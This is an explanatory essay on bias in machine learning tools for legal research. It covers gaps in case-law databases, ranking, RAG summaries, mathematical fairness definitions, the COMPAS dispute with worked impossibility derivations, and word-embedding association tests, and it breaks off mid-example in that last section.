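# Detecting and reducing bias in machine learning models used in legal research and other professional information services

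## What these services do and where bias can enter

A professional information service is a paid product that finds, organises or analyses specialist material for people whose work depends on it. Lawyers use these services to search for court decisions and statutes, doctors for clinical studies and treatment guidelines, and analysts for company filings and news. The services increasingly rely on machine learning, meaning software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Bias here means a systematic skew in what the software finds, how high it ranks a document, how it describes people or what it predicts. *Domain-specific Information Retrieval* (Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury, 2026), a survey of specialist search, notes that a missed court decision can have legal repercussions and that a missed clinical trial can lead medical reviewers to the wrong conclusion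 about a treatment.

Lawyers have very quickly adopted the newest of these tools, which write answers in prose. In a survey of 1,300 legal professionals by the software company 8am (2026), 69% used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for work, up from 31% a year before, and 42% used tools built for law. That survey's fieldwork ended in October 2025, according to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). Two surveys published in June 2026 measured any use of AI. State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) reports 62% among Texas attorneys, and Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports 83% among some 700 lawyers. The figures probably differ in large part because different groups of lawyers answered. Among the Texas users, 63% turn to ChatGPT and 30% to Westlaw or its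 assistant CoCounsel, and legal research is the most common use, so a good deal of legal research now happens in products that were not designed for it. Specialist tools are standard in the biggest firms. All 40 firms with at least 500 attorneys that gave details for Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) had them in 2025.

### One query from start to finish

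Suppose a lawyer in Boston represents a prisoner who was sitting in restraints when a guard pepper-sprayed him. She asks a research service whether courts in her region have let similar claims go to a jury.

The service can search only what its owner has collected. Providers fill their databases largely from free court websites, and the courts decide what goes there. If a panel of appeal judges labels its ruling an "opinion", the court must post it for free. A ruling with another label may be available only through PACER, the federal courts' paid docketing system, and providers seldom pay to fetch it unless a customer asks. In *Missing Decisions*, McAlister (2021) looked at roughly 34,000 rulings on the merits that federal appeals courts reported for one twelve-month period and found about 27% of them missing from Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law. One was *Jones v. Gelb*, a March 2017 ruling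 from the appeals court that covers Boston, which held that a jury could find malice in an officer who repeatedly pepper-sprayed a prisoner in full restraints. This is almost exactly the case the lawyer needs, but none of the three services would have shown it to her when McAlister wrote.

McAlister then matched court records for the first half of 2017 against Bloomberg Law, case by case. *Bottom-Rung Appeals* (2023) puts the missing share at about 39%. This figure is slightly high because it includes about 510 appeals in one drug litigation that a single published opinion settled. Of the 6,349 missing unpublished decisions that she could classify, 85% involved prisoners, criminal defendants or immigrants. In about 72%, the person appealing had no lawyer, compared with the usual 49% across these courts. Her counts are from 2017 and do not establish what the databases hold today, but providers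 still choose what to collect. In 2026 Legora, a newer provider, announced a collection with broad appellate coverage that included trial-court opinions only where the printed reporters carry them, with dockets and filings still to come.

Editors then sort the collection. At Westlaw, attorney-editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a case, and file them under more than 100,000 topic codes called Key Numbers. Colorado Lawyer's *Westlaw's Key Number System* stresses that these codes rest on the editors' interpretation of an opinion, not on the opinion itself. If an editor files a pepper-spray case only under prison discipline, a lawyer who browses under excessive force will miss it. *Why Do We Tell the Same Stories?* (Stefancic and Delgado, 2012; first published in 1989) goes further, arguing that indexing confines lawyers to ideas that already have a heading,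 which makes reform hard even to imagine. This claim is hard to test because nobody can count the arguments that lawyers never thought of.

Missing labels can also mislead. Legal databases attach warnings to decisions that later law has undermined. The law review article *Citing Slavery* reported that in 2020 neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis flagged cases involving enslaved people as questionable precedent, even where the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, had arguably superseded them. *Changing the persistent legacy of slavery in the law* (Ward, 2024) reported that a Michigan State University project has since gathered more than 12,000 such cases and over 40,000 that cite them.

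Next, the service matches the query to documents and ranks them. Older systems looked for the same words. Newer ones also use embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word by the words that tend to appear around it in a body of text. Software processes many sentences and adjusts the numbers until words with similar surroundings have similar lists, so that "pepper spray" ends up near "chemical agent". The same technique can produce a list for a whole passage, and the search engine then returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. This helps researchers who don't know which phrase a judge used. But embeddings also capture other associations in the text, including those between an occupation and a sex.

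Ranking also uses other signals. Research summarised by Verberne and colleagues found that legal professionals want results that match on title, document type, recency, depth, area of law, authority and the rank of the court. Most of these signals are sensible, but they also determine exposure, the share of users' attention that a document receives because of its rank. A ranker that favours high courts and well-known authority will tend to push down a short unpublished ruling for a prisoner without a lawyer. Customers cannot inspect the ranking formula. In 2021, a law librarian wrote in LLRX that two students had run the same search in the same service, with the same jurisdiction and content selected, and got different results. Neither they nor she could find out why. A comparison of six legal databases measures such differences across providers. Verberne and colleagues expect rank to matter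 less to professionals, who have reason to look past the first page. That protection weakens when software reads the results for them.

The next stage is the summary, which a language model writes. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes a reply to a prompt one fragment at a time. By itself, it answers from patterns in its training text without consulting any cases. In retrieval-augmented generation, the service first searches a collection of cases, then puts the passages it finds in the prompt with the lawyer's question and instructs the model to answer from them. Gaps in the collection and the search's ranking of results therefore affect the summary. If *Jones v. Gelb* allowed a type of claim but is missing from the collection, the model may report, in fluent prose, that no court in the region has allowed such a claim.

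Bias can also enter through the text a model is trained on. Greenberg (2026), in *Bias is implicit in all AI, even legal AI*, describes the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools as closed systems that draw only on the legal authorities in their own software, and advises lawyers to prefer such systems. This helps with invented cases but does much less to reduce stereotypes, because a closed system restricts what the model can retrieve without changing the text it learned to write from. Greenberg herself says that generative tools learn from historical internet data that already contains human bias.

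Finally, the lawyer may open a litigation analytics tool, which counts or predicts outcomes such as how often this judge grants similar motions, how long cases last, and what they settle for. LexisNexis advertises federal trial-court analytics built on over 17.5 million documents. The typical risk is that people use such a tool for something other than its intended purpose, which *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) calls deployment bias. For example, a count of a judge's past rulings can help a lawyer decide how to argue a motion. A firm might also use that count to screen potential clients, even though nobody tested it for that purpose.

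### Bias, preference and plain error

These examples involve different kinds of fault. A social bias is a systematic difference in output that is tied to a protected attribute, such as race or sex, and that the task does not justify. For example, a model shows social bias if it rates the same injury claim lower when the claimant has a typically Black name. A system preference is a built-in tendency to favour some material over other material, such as appellate over trial decisions, whether or not it is unfair. Every search engine needs preferences, because without them it would list results in random order.

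Ordinary errors are wrong outputs that do not lean in a particular direction. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, lists the common ones: cases that do not exist, real cases that do not support the point, decisions that a later court set aside, and weak arguments that concede too much. Retrieval has not eliminated these errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that reported hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for the leading legal research tools available at the time. A single invented citation is not evidence of bias, but it would be evidence of bias if a tool invented citations twice as often in questions about immigrants from one country. Only a comparison between groups could reveal that pattern.

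A system preference can become a social bias in much the same way. Collecting what courts post for free looks neutral, but McAlister found that its burden fell very unevenly, mainly on prisoners, defendants and immigrants. Her data cannot quite settle whether this is a social bias, because being a prisoner is not a protected attribute in the sense used here and she did not break the missing cases down by race. Verberne and colleagues think that societal bias is "less obvious" in the search results of technical fields such as law and medicine than on the open web. They cite no test of a legal service for this, and the bias may only be harder to see there.

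The definitions of bias are hardest to apply when a tool is accurate. A tool might correctly report that courts in a district have ruled against members of one ethnic group more often than against others who brought similar claims. Researchers would call this historical bias, which, as *ECHO* (2025) explains, can persist even in flawlessly sampled data because the institutions behind the data already favoured some people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a dependence on a sensitive characteristic that in principle should not be there. Applying this definition requires a judgment about what the courts should have done. The count of rulings is not enough to make that judgment, because weaker claims, a lack of lawyers or prejudiced judges could all produce the same total.

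It seems more useful to ask what the output is for. If a client wants to know how such claims have fared in this court, the figure properly answers her question, and a lawyer who hid it would serve her badly. But if the software uses the same figure to rank cases brought by that group lower, or to advise a firm against taking her on, the old pattern counts against a person whose own claim may be strong, and the task no longer justifies the difference. Fairness metrics, which compare a system's outputs or errors between groups, can measure the gap in both situations but don't distinguish one situation from the other.

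Even an accurate count of outcomes depends on which decisions the database holds. Among the missing decisions in McAlister's study, 2.8% were reversals, while the national reversal rate for the period was 7.8%. A tool that counted only the decisions in the database would probably have made appeals look more likely to succeed than they were. Nearly 7% of the missing decisions were reversals, partial reversals or remands, so the database also lacked rulings that a later appellant might have wanted to cite.

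### Who bears the harm

Writers on algorithmic fairness commonly distinguish harms of allocation, representation and quality of service, as *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) does, but warn that one case may involve several. In legal research, these harms affect different people.

An allocation harm is an unequal distribution of something valuable, which may be money, a lawyer's time or, as *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) points out, information. The client usually bears the harm, for example when her lawyer sees a discouraging prediction and settles for less or declines the case. Unequal information can also favour one side of a dispute. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, reviewed research on missing immigration rulings and observed that the Justice Department has all the decisions in its files, while lawyers for immigrants and defendants see only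 some of them.

Representational harm occurs when a model describes people in demeaning or stereotyped ways. It harms whoever the text is about, who may be the client or just as easily the opposing party or a witness. For example, a model might summarize a woman's testimony as emotional and a man's as forceful. As a witness, she has no account with the service and will never see the summary.

Quality-of-service harm means that a product works worse for some people than for others. In legal research, this harm affects the researcher first. A lawyer with imprisoned clients pays for a service that has little coverage of her field, then spends hours searching PACER for what is missing. Her clients either pay for those hours or go without the extra research. People who represent themselves have to do that work alone.

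The harms also differ in timing. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) observes that poor service often harms people as soon as the system produces its output, whereas an allocation harm may come a step later, depending on the system. In automated hiring or lending, the decision follows closely from the output. Software scores an applicant, the company accepts or rejects them, and an auditor who has the scores, the outcomes and the applicants' groups can compare rates. Greenberg notes that New York City requires employers to commission such an audit every year for automated hiring tools, and finds that bias in lawyers' own tools has received far less attention.

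In legal research, a lawyer decides which results to read and trust, combines them with what she already knows, and advises a client, who may ignore the advice. In court, an opponent responds, and the judge may decide on grounds unrelated to the search. A biased output therefore need not produce a biased outcome. A careful lawyer can correct a slanted summary, though a hurried one can turn a slight bias into bad advice. These effects are hard to trace because the service has the query, the firm has the file, and the court has the judgment, and the client's race or sex may not appear in any of them. Omissions are even harder to trace, because a brief that does not cite a case looks the same whether the lawyer read the case and found it unhelpful or never knew it existed.

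## Mathematical definitions of fairness and why they conflict

Bias is easiest to measure in litigation analytics, because the software's predictions can later be checked against court rulings. Suppose a tool uses the text of a motion (a formal request to a judge, such as a request to dismiss a claim) to predict whether the judge will grant it. The clients who file these motions belong to two groups, a and b, that differ in a protected attribute such as race. Researchers have defined fairness between such groups in several precise ways, and a tool generally cannot satisfy all of these definitions at once.

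In the formulas below, Y is 1 if the judge granted the motion and 0 if the judge denied it. Ŷ is 1 if the tool predicted a grant. G is the client's group, and P(A | B) is the share of motions with property B that also have property A. Many tools compute a score S, the estimated probability of a grant, and predict a grant when S passes a cut-off.

### What each definition requires of a motion predictor

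Deleting the protected attribute from the data is ineffective, according to Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, because other data usually reveal it, as a client's name or neighbourhood might in a motion. Deletion can also hurt people. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates the danger women pose. Most definitions of fairness therefore compare the tool's results across groups.

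Demographic parity requires the tool to predict grants at the same rate in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

Demographic parity requires a tool that predicts success for 40% of one group's motions to do the same for 40% of the other's. This seems wrong when judges grant one group's motions more often, because a tool that made no mistakes would fail. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection and add that a tool could pass by predicting carefully for one group and picking motions more or less at random from the other, so long as the percentages matched. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, thinks parity suits hiring and admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. Forecasting a ruling seems more like predicting crime.

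Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds instead, which compares the groups only among motions that ended the same way:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 0, the formula concerns denied motions, and the share for which the tool wrongly predicted a grant, the false positive rate (FPR), must be equal in the two groups. With y = 1, it concerns granted motions, and the share that the tool failed to predict, the false negative rate (FNR) or miss rate, must be equal too. A perfect tool passes this time. But if group a files routine motions with obvious answers and group b files close ones, even an excellent tool will make more errors on group b. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equalising the error rates then requires deliberately misclassifying some people, which may harm both groups. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022)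 proves the related result that, for almost any realistic mix of cases, some other policy is better than one constrained to equalised odds, even for decision makers with differing priorities.

Equal opportunity keeps half of that requirement:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

A weaker test requires only that winning motions have the same chance of being predicted correctly in each group. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends this test when overlooking winning motions is the greater concern. The test does not protect clients with losing motions. A tool could pass even if it wrongly predicted success for 10% of group a's losing motions and 50% of group b's, which would make group b's clients more likely to pay lawyers to file motions that fail.

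Predictive parity starts from the prediction and looks forward to the ruling:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

One definition of fairness requires a tool's precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), to be equal across groups. Precision is the share of predicted grants that turn out to be correct. If it is equal, a lawyer can rely on "likely to succeed" to the same degree for every client. But a tool can have equal precision while predicting far too few grants for one group. Suppose it correctly predicts 400 of group a's 500 winning motions and wrongly predicts 100 other grants, while for group b it correctly predicts only 40 of 300 winning motions and wrongly predicts 10 other grants. Precision is 80% in both groups, but the tool has missed 260 of group b's winning motions.

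Calibration within groups applies the same idea to the score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and each group g

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of outcomes in each group. For example, judges should grant 70% of the motions scored 70% in both group a and group b. Chouldechova's version requires only that the share be the same in both groups, so it also suits scores that are not probabilities. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a calibrated score can still be used to discriminate. A bank that wants to avoid minority borrowers can score applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. If both groups default equally often within each neighbourhood, the score is calibrated, but creditworthy people in poorer areas still don't get loans. A model that predicted the outcome of motions from the client's postcode alone, ignoring the argument,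 could also be calibrated.

Individual fairness does without group averages. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that similar people get similar treatment:

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are two motions, and d measures, from 0 to 1, how much they differ in ways that matter to the task. M(x) gives the tool's probabilities of predicting a grant or a denial for x, and D is the distance between two such sets of probabilities. If d is 0.05, the tool's chance of predicting a grant may differ between the two motions by at most five percentage points. The main difficulty is choosing d. A famous firm and a prisoner writing by hand might file motions with the same legal argument. If d counts the lawyer's reputation as a relevant difference, the tool may rate the prisoner's motion far lower and still satisfy the definition. Dwork and colleagues want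 the measure to be public and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that the definition does not help compare people who are not similar.

The definitions so far limit disparities between groups or between individuals. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in an expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, distinguish limits on disparities from limits on the influence of the protected attribute itself. Counterfactual fairness is of the latter kind. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require the same prediction for a person in the actual world and in a world where that person belonged to the other group:

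P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ(b) = y | X = x, G = a), for every prediction y

X is everything else in the file, and Ŷ(b) is the prediction the tool would have made if the same client had belonged to group b. Working that out requires a causal model, a set of assumptions about what influences what. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars and crash more often. Members of one race also like red cars but don't crash more often. Pricing by colour overcharges members of that race even though it never uses race, so it violates the definition.

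For a motion, the auditor would have to do more than swap the client's name. They would also have to decide what else would have been different, such as where the client lived or which lawyer took the case. As *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out, somebody has to choose which alternative world to compare with. Another problem arises when the judge is prejudiced. The client's race then does affect the ruling, but a counterfactually fair tool must leave that effect out, so it would give a lawyer the wrong estimate of her client's actual chances.

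Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two are basically equivalent. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that it is trivially easy to satisfy demographic parity while violating counterfactual fairness. Silva has a stake in the debate as one of the original proposers of counterfactual fairness, but his argument seems correct. For example, a tool could predict grants only for well-drafted motions from group A and badly drafted motions from group B. If half of each group's motions are well drafted, the tool predicts grants at the same rate for both groups, which satisfies demographic parity. But a client whose drafting stayed the same would get the opposite prediction in the other group, which violates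 counterfactual fairness.

### The COMPAS dispute

According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), researchers on educational and employment tests found in the 1960s and 1970s that definitions of fairness could conflict. The problem became famous in 2016 because of COMPAS, a Northpointe product that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Northpointe built COMPAS to help probation officers choose treatment, but that courts also used it in sentencing. In one Wisconsin case, a judge cited a defendant's high score in sentencing him to eleven years, and the state's supreme court upheld the use of COMPAS in July 2016.

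The news organisation ProPublica had by then obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to arrest records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treats any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend. These are its counts for Black and white defendants, with the rates calculated from them.

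| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher score. Northpointe emphasized precision, which was similar for the two groups. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel defended the scores on similar grounds in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found that each risk category corresponded to roughly the same rearrest rate for both races: 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants in the low category, 53% and 56% in the medium,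 and 73% and 75% in the high.

Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high categories. Two results weaken this objection. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the ratio of false positive rates grew to about three to one, and Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained at a stricter cut-off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right because they were measuring different things. Both sides' arithmetic is correct, but that does not settle which measure a court should care about.

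### Deriving the conflict

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are linked by an identity. Take N motions from one group, with base rate p, meaning that the judge grants a share p of them. There are then pN winning motions. The tool finds all of these except the share it misses, so it makes (1 − FNR) × pN correct predictions of a grant. Precision fixes how many wrong ones come with them. At a precision of 0.8 there is one wrong prediction for every four right ones, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones for each right one. Multiply the correct predictions by that ratio, divide by the (1 − p)N denied motions, and N cancels:

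FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, only the first factor on the right differs between them. Their false positive rates must therefore differ, unless the tool produces no false positives or finds no winners.

Suppose the judge grants 50% of 1,000 motions from group a and 30% of 1,000 from group b, and the tool has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups. The identity then gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group a and 0.3/0.7 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 8.6%, for group b.

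| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Granted, tool predicted a grant | 400 | 240 |
| Granted, tool predicted a denial | 100 | 60 |
| Denied, tool predicted a grant | 100 | 60 |
| Denied, tool predicted a denial | 400 | 640 |
| Precision | 400 of 500 = 80% | 240 of 300 = 80% |
| Miss rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 60 of 300 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 60 of 700 = 8.6% |

An auditor who compares false positive rates will say that the tool misleads group a, because it wrongly predicts grants for that group's losing motions more than twice as often as for group b's. From the same table, an auditor who applies demographic parity will say that the tool disadvantages group b, because it predicts grants for only 30% of that group's motions and 50% of group a's.

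Adjusting the tool to remove one difference between the groups creates another. To raise group b's false positive rate to 20%, the tool must wrongly predict wins for 140 of the group's 700 losing motions. If it still correctly predicts 240 wins, precision for group b drops to 240 out of 380, or 63%. Keeping precision at 80% with those 140 errors would require 560 correct predictions of wins, but group b has only 300 winning motions.

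The identity also explains much of the gap in false positive rates in the COMPAS table. If white defendants had the same precision and miss rate as Black defendants but kept their own base rate of 39%, their false positive rate would be about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. The rest of the gap in the real data arises because COMPAS missed a much larger share of white reoffenders.

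Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a corresponding result for scores with no cut-off applied. They set three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people with the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people without it. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

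The conflict follows from simple algebra. Let h be the average score of granted motions and l the average score of denied ones, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p × h + (1 − p) × l. For group a, with p = 0.5, this reduces to 1 − h = l. For group b, with p = 0.3, it becomes 0.3 × (1 − h) = 0.7 × l. Both equations hold only if l is 0 and h is 1, so every granted motion must score 100% and every denied motion zero. If the base rates are equal, giving every motion the base rate as its score also meets all three conditions, but the score then doesn't distinguish a lawyer's motion from any other. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so a partner who estimates chances from experience faces the same constraint as the software.

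Smola and Smola extend the conflict to pairs of definitions. If base rates differ and each definition applies to the whole range of scores, a useful but imperfect score cannot meet any two of demographic parity, equalised odds and the requirement that a score mean the same in both groups. They also prove that no finite checklist of such comparisons is enough to show that a tool is fair, because if the groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will show a difference. This second result is less damaging than it sounds, because it treats every difference in the data as potentially unfair, including differences that no auditor would object to.

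### How much the conflict matters in practice

The theorems concern exact equality, which hardly anyone needs. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score that comes close to meeting their conditions must also come close to one of the two exceptions, but their proof leaves open how close. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) measure the room for compromise. One of their illustrations uses base rates of 30% and 50%, as in the motion example, and allows a gap of five percentage points between groups in false positive rate, miss rate and overall accuracy. If t is the tolerance and e is the gap in base rates, the share of all combinations of false positive and miss rates that can stay within the tolerance is 4t/e − 4t²/e², which is 75% in this case.

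That figure is slightly too favourable, because equal accuracy is easy to achieve. Any tool whose false positive rate equals its miss rate will be equally accurate for two groups with the same error rates, whatever their base rates. Precision is harder to equalise, but allowing small gaps between groups helps. Suppose the motion tool improves slightly. For group a, it finds 380 of the 500 winners and wrongly predicts that 60 losers will win. For group b, it finds 240 of 300 winners and wrongly predicts a win for 49 of 700 losers. The miss rates are then 24% and 20%, the false positive rates 12% and 7%, and precision 86% and 83%. Every gap is within five points, but the tool misses 20 more winners in group a than before.

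Bell and colleagues then looked for such compromises in 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets. For predicting employment in New York, they could meet the constraints for both sex and race however many people they selected. They found no solution for a Ukrainian school examination in German, where the outcome was about three times as common among rural pupils as among urban ones. They also found none between the sexes in the Ukrainian language examination, although the base rates were only 6 percentage points apart (4% and 11%), so a small gap does not guarantee a solution when the outcome is rare. The searches selected people whose outcomes the researchers already knew, so a successful search shows only that a fair selection exists. Training a model to find that selection before the outcomes are known is harder.

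Another response is to choose the metric according to the harm an error causes. Chouldechova notes that a high risk score can bring a heavier penalty in one setting and extra help in another, so the same error may hurt or benefit the person. Bell and colleagues suggest comparing miss rates when a tool is used to allocate assistance, since a miss means that someone who needed help went without. The same reasoning applies to a firm that uses a motion predictor to decide which clients to accept. A miss can leave a client who has a good case without a lawyer, and since nobody then files the motion, the error never appears in the data. Equal opportunity seems the right test there, even though the auditor can only approximate it from the motions that lawyers did file. A lender deciding which predicted wins to finance would care more about precision.

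Corbett-Davies and Goel would drop these group comparisons and apply one threshold to everyone. For example, a lawyer might recommend filing a motion whenever its estimated chance of success is above 40%, whoever the client is. Equally promising motions then get equal treatment, and any difference in error rates between groups comes from differences in the cases. This approach is hard to fault for advice to a single client if the estimates are good. They accept exceptions where decisions have wider effects, such as lending policies that could change the distribution of wealth over time. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that reporting any one metric alone can hide the trade-off.

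The most serious reply is that Y may not measure the intended outcome. COMPAS is supposed to predict reoffending, but the data record arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model trained on arrests can overstate the risk for Black defendants, a problem they call label bias. The conflict arises from the base rates of 51% and 39%, which may themselves contain label bias. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) stresses that designers choose the outcome variable as a proxy for what they want to know, and *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) accepts rearrest as a proxy only with heavy qualifications.

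*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had also made a data-processing error. Among people scored too recently for a full two-year follow-up, it kept those who had been rearrested and dropped those who had not. Correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. By Chouldechova's identity, however, a lower base rate with the same error rates means lower precision, so the scores were less reliable than either side's figures indicated.

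Courts record rulings accurately, but a motion predictor still has this problem if a firm reads its predictions as a measure of merit. Suppose that 100 of the 700 denied motions in group b of the worked example deserved to succeed, and that the tool, having learned from past rulings, predicted denial for all 100. Judged against the recorded rulings, the tool missed 60 of 300 granted motions, a rate of 20%, equal to group a's. Judged against the rulings the judge should have made, it missed 160 of 400, or 40%. The tool therefore satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded rulings while repeating the unjust denials. The record may also be incomplete. McAlister found that the appeals missing from databases were mostly unsuccessful, so even p can depend on what a provider collects.

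Someone who distrusts the rulings can use demographic parity, which does not depend on Y. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) connects it with the assumption that the groups are really alike in what matters. Another option, from Kusner and colleagues, is to predict only from factors that the protected attribute does not cause. They argue that this makes the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity irrelevant. Both approaches rely instead on an assumption that the rulings cannot confirm. A third option, adjusting the data until the base rates match, can still leave a disparity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a hiring study in which such resampling seemed to reach parity, but a comparison with audit data still found a disparity of about 10%.

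### Ranked lists and free text

These calculations all assume a definite prediction for each case and a definite outcome to check it against, and even a small departure from that changes the mathematics. Litigation analytics tools also predict durations and amounts, such as the size of a settlement. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds that, for such outcomes, disparities in one part of the range can cancel disparities in another, so the impossibility result no longer follows automatically. The result holds again under extra conditions, for example if one group's share of cases rises or falls steadily as the outcome grows and the average prediction changes no faster than the outcome itself.

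Fairness definitions designed for yes-or-no predictions fit a ranked list of cases even less well. Search software puts cases in order rather than labelling each one relevant or irrelevant, so moving one case up pushes another down. An auditor can still apply the definitions by treating the top ten results as predictions of relevance. Equal opportunity would then require that the same proportion of relevant cases about each group reach the top ten. Checking this requires people to judge relevance, which depends on the lawyer's purpose, and to label cases by group, which is difficult because one opinion may involve an employer, several workers and a dozen witnesses. The test would also treat first and tenth place as equal, so researchers who study rankings measure exposure instead.

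Free text has no fixed set of outputs to count. A summary can mention a ruling but play it down, or describe two plaintiffs accurately but in very different tones, and neither is a false positive. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that fairness in the rigorous sense of these definitions is intractable for general-purpose language models, because one model serves so many populations and uses, each with its own requirements. The argument is strongest against certifying a model as fair in general. Researchers can still run narrow tests, asking a model for a yes-or-no answer or a sum of money and comparing the results across groups, but these tests don't measure the prose that lawyers read.

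The paper's other argument, that a system built from fair components can still be unfair, applies directly to retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose a search places eight out of ten relevant cases about each group in its top twenty results, but most of those about group b rank in the lower half. The language model then receives only the first ten results and summarises them all equally well. The search passes an equal opportunity test at twenty results and the summariser passes its own test, yet the final answer omits most of the relevant cases about group b.

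## Analysis of legal text: stereotypes in judicial opinions and the models trained on them

Legal software learns from court opinions, so researchers have looked for bias in the opinions themselves. They train word embeddings on millions of rulings and measure which words are close together. If "woman" is closer to "denied" than "man" is, the difference comes from the rulings. But a stereotype in an embedding may not affect a lawyer's search results, and most studies of legal text don't test whether it does.

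### The Word Embedding Association Test

Most of these studies use the Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, a psychology experiment that times people as they sort words. People usually sort faster when flowers share a button with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of how strongly people link the ideas. The embedding test replaces reaction time with a measure of how close the words' vectors are to each other.

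The researcher chooses two lists of target words to represent the groups, for example male and female terms. Two lists of attribute words represent ideas that the text may link to those groups, for example granting and denying.

Closeness here means cosine similarity. Treat each word's numbers as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

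cos(w, a) = (w · a) / (|w| × |a|)

To get the top of the fraction, multiply the two words' numbers in pairs and add the results. To get the bottom, multiply the lengths of the two arrows. Each target word w then receives a score, its average similarity to the first attribute list, A, minus its average similarity to the second, B:

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size d compares the scores of the two target lists, X and Y:

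d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words

It runs from −2 to 2, and by convention 0.5 in either direction is a medium effect.

Suppose each word has only two numbers, with "granted" at (1, 0), "denied" at (0, 1) and "he" at (4, 3). The arrow for "he" has length 5, so the similarity of "he" to "granted" is 4/5, or 0.8.

| Target word | Numbers | Similarity to "granted" | Similarity to "denied" | Score |
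|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| man | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| she | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| woman | (2, 2) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

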